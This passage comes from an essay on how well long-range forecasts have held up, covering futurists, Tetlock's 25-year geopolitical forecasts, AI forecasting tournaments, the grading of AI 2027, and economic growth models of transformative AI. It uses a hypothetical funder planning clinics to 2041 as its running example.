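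In about eight weeks, Arb collected roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, picked out the predictions about technology and its effects, and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated how far each departed from what people believed at the time. Karnofsky counted the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. He left the ambiguous ones, which included near misses, out of his percentages, but the last column below counts them as failures.

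| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he wrongly predicted that cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Arb could mark 17 of Heinlein's difficult predictions right or wrong, and one was right. Two of Heinlein's predictions contradicted each other, since he wrote both that medicine would conquer the common cold and that people would still be looking for a cure.

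Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as thoughtful people usually do at something they try casually. He thought forecasts about AI deserved more trust than theirs, because researchers had put far more work into them.

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, disagreed. *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* (Linch, 2022) summarises his review, which found that the record of futurists was quite bad overall and took this as evidence against current attempts to forecast the distant future. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the people himself. He counted a prediction as right only if it was true as written, so near misses counted as wrong. By this standard, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. The highest score was 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly been too vague to score.

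Strictness about near misses explains only a small part of the gap, as the table's last two columns show, and how each scorer treated vague passages explains more. Luu complained that Arb had marked as correct some passages he would not have called predictions at all, including a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. But he accepted that the three writers would still have scored much better than his futurists under stricter rules. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whom each chose to score. People who sell bold visions of the future may be worse forecasters than people who write about it on the side.

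Karnofsky and Luu both examined Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and 2019, which volunteers later rated, but they interpreted some of the ratings differently. Karnofsky reported that the predictions about 2009 were true about as often as false, while false predictions about 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu objected that the volunteers had skipped many questions, so adding up all their votes gave a misleading total. When he averaged the votes on each prediction about 2019, only 3 of 105 were rated plainly true.

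They also had different purposes. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range predictions deserve any attention, and for that a hit rate of 40% on surprising claims is impressive. He drew the same lesson from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Later judges called about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser examined that assessment in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) and thought Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident, because he read them as claiming 90–95% confidence. Karnofsky replied that people can be overconfident and still have interesting things to say. The clinic funder, however, has to put a probability into her calculation, and she can't learn from Arb's scoring or Luu's whether events that a futurist calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

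### Tetlock's 25-year forecasts

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, asked people for probability forecasts about world politics. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasts scored.

In both 1988 and 1997, the forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine as experts on borders, because of their careers or publications. The others were well-educated generalists.

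Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One was to predict that nothing would change. The other was to give every case the frequency with which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance. The average scores at 25 years were:

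| Subject | Experts | Non-experts | True frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The experts were better than non-experts at forecasting which changes involving nuclear weapons would happen within 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

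Expertise made no difference to forecasts of border changes. Experts gave the changes that occurred an average probability of only 37%, slightly less than non-experts did, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand what breaks up a state. The nuclear specialists could also forecast fairly well by asking a few questions, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it felt its existence was threatened.

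A planner can ask which of these subjects her own question resembles. If she wants to know whether a malaria vaccine now in early trials will be in use by 2041, her question is more like the nuclear one, because the vaccine has to pass known stages that specialists can watch. Whether a government will still be paying rural nurses then is more like the question about borders, and a careful generalist may help her as much as a specialist.

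She can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities rise sensibly as the period gets longer. If an event has a 10% chance in every five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over 15 years and about 41% over 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates by less than this calculation implied. The proliferation experts came closest to it. Averaging several people's answers also helped, especially at 25 years.

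These results weaken a common claim that forecasting is hopeless beyond five years. Tetlock himself had written that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, apart from the obvious and occasional lucky hits. But he and his colleagues deliberately chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance of success. The nuclear results depend on just three countries that changed status. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they rounded many small risks down, and 65% of all their answers were zero. At five years, the experts scored no better on nuclear weapons than someone who predicted no change.

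### A change larger than any in the record

Every forecast here made after 1930 concerned a world in which rich economies grew by at most a few per cent a year. Economists still dispute whether AI would push growth far beyond that. If it did, the nearest precedent in this record would be the start of the Industrial Revolution, and the best economists of that time misjudged how far it would go. This single case shows that able people can study such a change closely without recognising its size, but it is too little evidence to say how often forecasters make that mistake.

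Good scores from calm periods can also mislead, because a forecaster who gives disasters low probabilities scores well until one happens. In 1997 Tetlock asked his forecasters about nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years and the others gave 13%, so the experts scored better when no war came. If one had broken out before 2007, Tetlock and colleagues calculate, the experts would have had the worse average Brier score on the war questions, 0.85 against 0.73. Specialists are not always the more optimistic group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were more pessimistic than superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

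How much of the record of past forecasts still applies depends on why each variable changed slowly. AI could make a forecast of the adult population in 2041 wrong only by causing or preventing deaths, or moving people, on a very large scale, but it could make a forecast of the number of trained nurses wrong just by shortening their training.

The funder can allow for this with a weighted average. Suppose past errors lead her to expect a 90% chance that the number of patients in 2041 will fall within her planning range if the world changes no faster than it has since 1930. She thinks the chance would be only 30% after a transformation. If she puts the probability of transformation by 2041 at 25%, her overall chance is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. If she raises that probability to 70%, her overall chance falls to 48%. She can check the 90% against old population projections, but she has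 no comparable cases from which to estimate the 30%.

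## How forecasts about AI have scored so far

The funder has no past transformation on which to base her 30% estimate, but she can check how well people have predicted recent progress in AI. Most of the forecasts that can now be checked looked three years ahead or less, and they mainly concerned how AI systems would perform on tests rather than how they would affect clinics or wages. They still give her some idea of whom to consult and in which direction forecasters tend to err.

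### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, nine in climate and 15 in long-run risks in general. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well tended to hold particular views about the distant future.

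Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster groups with expert groups and asked for new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the dangers of faster research, says each participant spent dozens of hours on the process.

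Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments work poorly for such questions because feedback comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. The XPT therefore rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting what others would forecast, as well as for accuracy, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

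There is some evidence that a bonus for predicting other people's answers leads respondents to put effort into their own. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which some respondents learned that they would earn most by predicting the answers of a separate team of superforecasters. They spent as long on the questions, and consulted as many sources, as respondents paid for being right. The weakness of such a bonus is that anyone who expects an error in the superforecasters' answers earns more by repeating it.

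Karger and colleagues found that after four months of discussion and attempted persuasion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The participants most worried about AI had also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The study was an imperfect test of debate because about half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and some participants later said they were putting in less effort by the time the two sides met. Still, a planner who brings specialists and generalists together should be prepared for the two groups to end with different estimates.

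### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that AI systems achieved.

| Test | What it consists of | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
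|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so a good forecaster who answers dozens of questions will sometimes see one happen. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying. They also favour the experts, who gave the actual results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But rapid improvement in language models contributed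 to all four, and counting them as one result lowers the odds to about 3 to 1.

In an earlier contest, between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in that contest too. By the second year machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. A planner who consults superforecasters about AI capabilities should therefore ask how they have changed their forecasts since AI progress last surprised them.

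Caution about technology in general cannot explain these errors, because the XPT's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and the median domain expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and domain experts had expected 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount.

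One possible reason is that a company can release a better language model within months, while hydrogen and carbon capture need factories, finance and customers. If so, the funder should suspect that forecasts predict diagnostic software too late and new vaccine plants too early. But a few questions in two fields are not enough to establish a general rule.

### Forecasters against simple rules

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst XPT groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Expertise had helped on AI, but the questions also covered weapons and climate technology, and the experts did worse on climate technology. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.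 A planner therefore gains much more by consulting experienced forecasters instead of a well-read friend than by choosing between superforecasters and domain experts.

Individual forecasters, however, did not beat two rules that need no judgment, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), experts in Tetlock's earlier research also had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

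For next year's budget, the funder can start from last year's figures and ask any forecaster who departs from them to explain why. The rules are less useful for 2041, because predicting no change will miss a transformation. Extending a trend could predict one, but only if she chooses the right curve. If AI could handle 45-minute tasks a year ago and 90-minute tasks today, a straight line gives 135 minutes next year and steady doubling gives 180. Five years from now, the straight line gives a little over five hours and doubling gives 48.

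Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than relying on most individuals. It raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top sixth. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", but not that they beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and the median forecasts for carbon capture were wrong by factors of 32 and 60.

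### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped to use the near-term scores to judge whom to trust about the rest of the century, but the most accurate participants held no common view of the long run that a planner could adopt.

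The test was weak. Participants differed little in overall accuracy, and 38 questions measure one person's skill only roughly, so it could have missed a modest relationship. Better short-run evidence may not settle the matter either. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and had them look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the two sides began about 25 percentage points apart and expected the best single question to close about one point of that gap.

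### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

Forecasters could have learned from the XPT's errors by the time LEAP began in 2025. Two of LEAP's forecasts for 2026 suggest that many forecasters were still too cautious.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025 the panel forecast the best score that AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

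The test was small, though. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for three different problems in total. The rise from 7% to 33% therefore represents four problems, and GPT-5.2 solved only two more than the earlier models combined. The forecast was still far too low, but the size of the error depends on a few problems.

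In spring 2026 the panel forecast how high the record for METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The horizon is METR's estimate of the length of software task that a model completes four times in five, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. That exceeded the public's forecast and was about nine tenths of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

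The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is about 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, and Mythos reached the first doubling within three weeks of the survey's opening. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts here, the reverse of the XPT result, so the funder can't assume superforecasters are always more cautious.

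### When enthusiasts forecast

People who expect AI to advance quickly have made errors of their own. At the turn of 2025, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, answered a survey about the year ahead. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results:

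| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
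| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks. Two of their forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later so, as in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not show which long-run view was better.

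Some individuals expected much faster progress than occurred. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and none did. Famous failures like these are easy to find, which may be why sceptics remember them better than forecasts that were too cautious.

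### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the story's writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to make it as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

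In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of the AI 2027 scenario. They compared the actual pace of change with the pace predicted for each number in the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 0.65. If that pace held, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would stretch to about 32 (21/0.65), and the events it set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

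The average combines very different results. The story predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the prediction and 0.66 times that of another. There are two versions because the graph that accompanied the story contained an error. AI's speedup of AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of the starting speedup.

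The overall score also depended on how the graders combined these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the graders averaged by category to stop it from dominating. A plain average of the 15 would have been 0.75, and their median was 0.84. The graders judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they were grading their own predictions, and they admitted that one long passage had already been true when they published it. They also admitted they were wrong about competition. The story put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its actual lead was at most about two months.

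The 0.65 figure is from February 2026. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story and that valuation had roughly caught up. For the funder, the difference between 0.65 and 1 is small, because either pace would bring superintelligence long before 2041 if the rest of the story came true. The first year's grades also cannot test the most important part of the story, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

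Ajeya Cotra's older model used the growth of spending, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. According to Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. That error made the overall estimate wrong, although an energy planner who needed only the forecast of data-centre spending could still have relied on that part.

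### From test scores to patients

If forecasters underestimate what AI can do, they might also underestimate how soon it will change the clinics that the funder supports, but the few forecasts of social effects that anyone has scored missed in both directions. The 2025 survey's respondents expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned. An outdated starting figure explains only part of this error, since tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, less than the companies earned. The same respondents expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

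Kokotajlo's first scenario, written in 2021 about how AI might develop up to 2026, had a similar mixture. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the later scenario, AI 2027, praises the first one as almost entirely right. AI beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, but it affected society more slowly than he expected, and the wave of AI-generated propaganda he had forecast did not arrive.

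Revenue may follow capability closely because customers can start paying for a better model the day it appears. Public opinion depends on how millions of people react, and health care depends on many steps between the model and the patient. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive as fast as people who expect transformative AI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it much later predict. Epoch AI finds that the survey largely supports him, except on revenue.

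Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work hard, because their tasks tend to have clear goals and quick feedback, and to come one at a time. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Later tools may do better, and Anthropic's technical staff estimated in a survey that AI had doubled their coding speed, but those were their own impressions.

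Errors about capability can disrupt a plan even when adoption is slow. Suppose the funder expects that in 2032 software will diagnose as well as a doctor, and allows eight more years for trials, licences and training. Her patients would then stop needing the clinics in 2040, a year before her plan ends. If the software arrives in 2029 and adoption still takes eight years, they would stop needing the clinics in 2037, and she would lose four years of use instead of one. AI might also shorten the eight years, for instance by training the nurses.

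But suppose the software also needs reliable electricity, which the district will not have until 2041. Her patients will then keep using the clinics until that year whether the software arrives in 2029 or 2032, so her forecast of the power grid matters more than her forecast of AI.

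## Growth models, economists' forecasts and interest rates

Economists who expect AI to raise growth only modestly argue that however good machines become at some tasks, the tasks they can't do will hold back the whole economy, just as the funder's diagnostic software was useless until her district had reliable electricity. Other economists think AI may eventually do nearly every task, and in their models growth then becomes far faster than any country has experienced.

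### Bottlenecks in one equation

A production function is an equation that turns inputs into output, and one simple example can give both results. Suppose machines do a share *a* of the economy's work and people do the rest. *A* measures how much machines accomplish at their tasks, *H* measures how much people accomplish at theirs, and total output is

Y = 1 / (a/A + (1 − a)/H)

*A* and *H* both start at 1, so output does too. The table gives output after machines improve while people's productivity stays the same.

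| Share of work that machines do | Output if machines become 10 times as productive | Output if machines become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so on this reasoning even infinite free software would make Americans only about 2% richer. Machine work and human work are hard to substitute for each other in this equation, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Whenever that elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Economists call the slow tasks "weak links".

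Spending shifts towards the weak links. If machines do half the work and become ten times as productive, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 50% to 91%, because machine work is so much cheaper. In a health system, diagnosis might cost almost nothing while most of the budget goes to nurses. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, the economist William Baumol's explanation of why services such as health care grow more expensive as manufactured goods grow cheaper.

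Growth could still surge for a time even if output is limited. If AI doubled an economy's output over ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, compared with only 1.4 points if the doubling took fifty years. In either case the extra growth would end unless machines took over more tasks or people became more productive.

If machines do everything, including building more machines, no human task limits growth. Suppose a machine produces output worth half its cost each year, its owner spends 40% of that output on new machines, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The number of machines and their total output then both grow by 10% a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1). If better designs doubled what each machine produced, growth would rise to 30% a year.

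*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed many models of this kind. In these models, fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it without automated production. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output.

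Growth itself could accelerate if AI automated both. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the models in that review allow "hyperbolic" growth, in which each doubling of output takes less time than the last. If output took 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on, it would become infinite in these models after 40 years. A real economy would reach physical limits before then, but the models don't show how fast it would be growing when it did.

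In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether growth could become about ten times as fast, as it did around the Industrial Revolution. One of their arguments is based on increasing returns to scale. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output, and the extra workers also produce new ideas, so output more than doubles. For much of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, but this cycle weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restart it, since an economy that produced more could build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu also expected the number of AI workers to grow quickly, and output to jump if AI automated many tasks within a short period.

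They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They found that none ruled out explosive growth, but thought high confidence in it was unjustified because land, energy and capital might be hard to expand quickly. They put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour, according to Karger and colleagues.

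### How much work will people still do?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a very different estimate in 2024, that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would change by the cost saving on each. If AI affects just under 5% of tasks over ten years and cuts their cost by about 15%, productivity rises by about 0.7% in that time. Karger and colleagues report that he considered most tasks exposed to AI low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both.

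Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made more generous assumptions and estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, or 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. They started from estimates of what GPT-4, a model released in 2023, could do with added software. To plan for 2041, the funder also needs to know which other tasks AI will be able to do by then.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used US data to estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of human labour. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. After twenty years of a 3-point advantage, a task would be about 80% more productive than if people had kept doing it. In a conversation summarised by Markus' Academy (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026), they attributed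 about half of past economic growth to automation.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future allow very different results. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), quotes a projection that output will be 4% higher by 2040, which is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and that an explosion in growth might be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), describes a much faster scenario from the same paper, in which rapid progress like that of computer chips spreads throughout the economy and growth reaches 13% by 2040. He expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 draft that their numbers may change.

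Coey thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints. In the table above, even unlimited machine productivity raises output only tenfold if people still do 10% of the work, and a hundredfold if they do 1%. Even with evidence that AI can do half of today's tasks, we can't infer how long the last tenth will take to automate. Jones (2026) concluded in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

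He also warned that weak links might make the dangers arrive sooner. AI that could write software better than any person could not transform the economy until people had done other work, but someone could use it immediately to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A planner who expects slow economic growth should not assume that risks from AI will also grow slowly.

Jones has since worked on a common framework with Anton Korinek, who has modelled much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Such scenarios help a planner work out the consequences of each path of AI progress, but she still needs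 estimates of how likely each path is.

### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues collected such probabilities between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" (27 from the AI industry and 25 who worked on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Everyone forecast the US economy, first taking all possibilities into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The table gives each group's average probability for each scenario.

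| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Complete half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Complete almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
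| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The rapid scenario required AI to be able to perform the tasks as cheaply and reliably as people do now, even if society was not yet using it. A respondent could therefore believe in the scenario and still expect regulators or hospitals to delay the technology's use for years.

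The next table gives the median growth forecasts. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th, so they show how uncertain a typical respondent was.

| Yearly growth in US output | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all possibilities | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
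| 2045–2049, all possibilities | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The modest forecasts for 2025–2029 are easy to understand, since AI reaches the rapid scenario's abilities only by the end of that period. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more surprising, because the median economist expected growth only one percentage point higher than without assuming the rapid scenario, even though machines that surpass people at most tasks would have existed for at least 15 years by then. For comparison, US growth averaged about 4.1% a year between 1951 and 1973.

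Economists most often explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up clearly in productivity. Many also expected an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of energy and chips to slow growth. Some thought the rapid scenario could itself reduce output through mass withdrawal from work, social unrest or a catastrophe, which helps explain why the low end of their range is only 1%.

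The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, also reports that the most optimistic respondents, those whose forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth, tended to expect AI to make major scientific discoveries that would outweigh every obstacle. Some thought US output might stop being a useful measure, because it was unclear whether activity in space would count towards it.

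Superforecasters have underestimated progress on AI tests before, so the 12.6% probability they gave the rapid scenario may be too low. This error should affect their forecast of 4.0% growth within that scenario less, because they were asked to assume the progress. That forecast depends instead on their judgment of how economies absorb new technology, and nobody has yet scored their long-range forecasts on that subject.

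The groups may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists to take a survey that took about eight hours. Only 147 of them, or 3%, completed it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The researchers had hoped for about 50 very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but got two. They gave extra weight to economists from underrepresented regions and levels of experience, which made little difference to the main results. Weighting cannot correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts and everyone else invited.

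Forecasters may also have kept their forecasts too close to past values because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. In February 2026 LEAP put a shorter version of the questions to its own panel. Economists on the panel gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Their median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 under that scenario was 4.0%, compared with 3.5%. The higher probability might reflect recent progress in AI or a different group of economists.

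### Why economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. He wrote that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of their spread, into parts.

They illustrated the method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise, so her average forecast is 4.4%. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise, for an average of about 2.8%. If the first adopted the second's probability but kept her own growth forecasts, her average would fall to 2.6%. Most of the forecasters' disagreement is therefore about AI progress, as Cunningham thought.

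The real forecasts had a different pattern. This table divides the variance in forecasts of growth in 2045–2049.

| Source of variance | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 65.1% | 78.3% |
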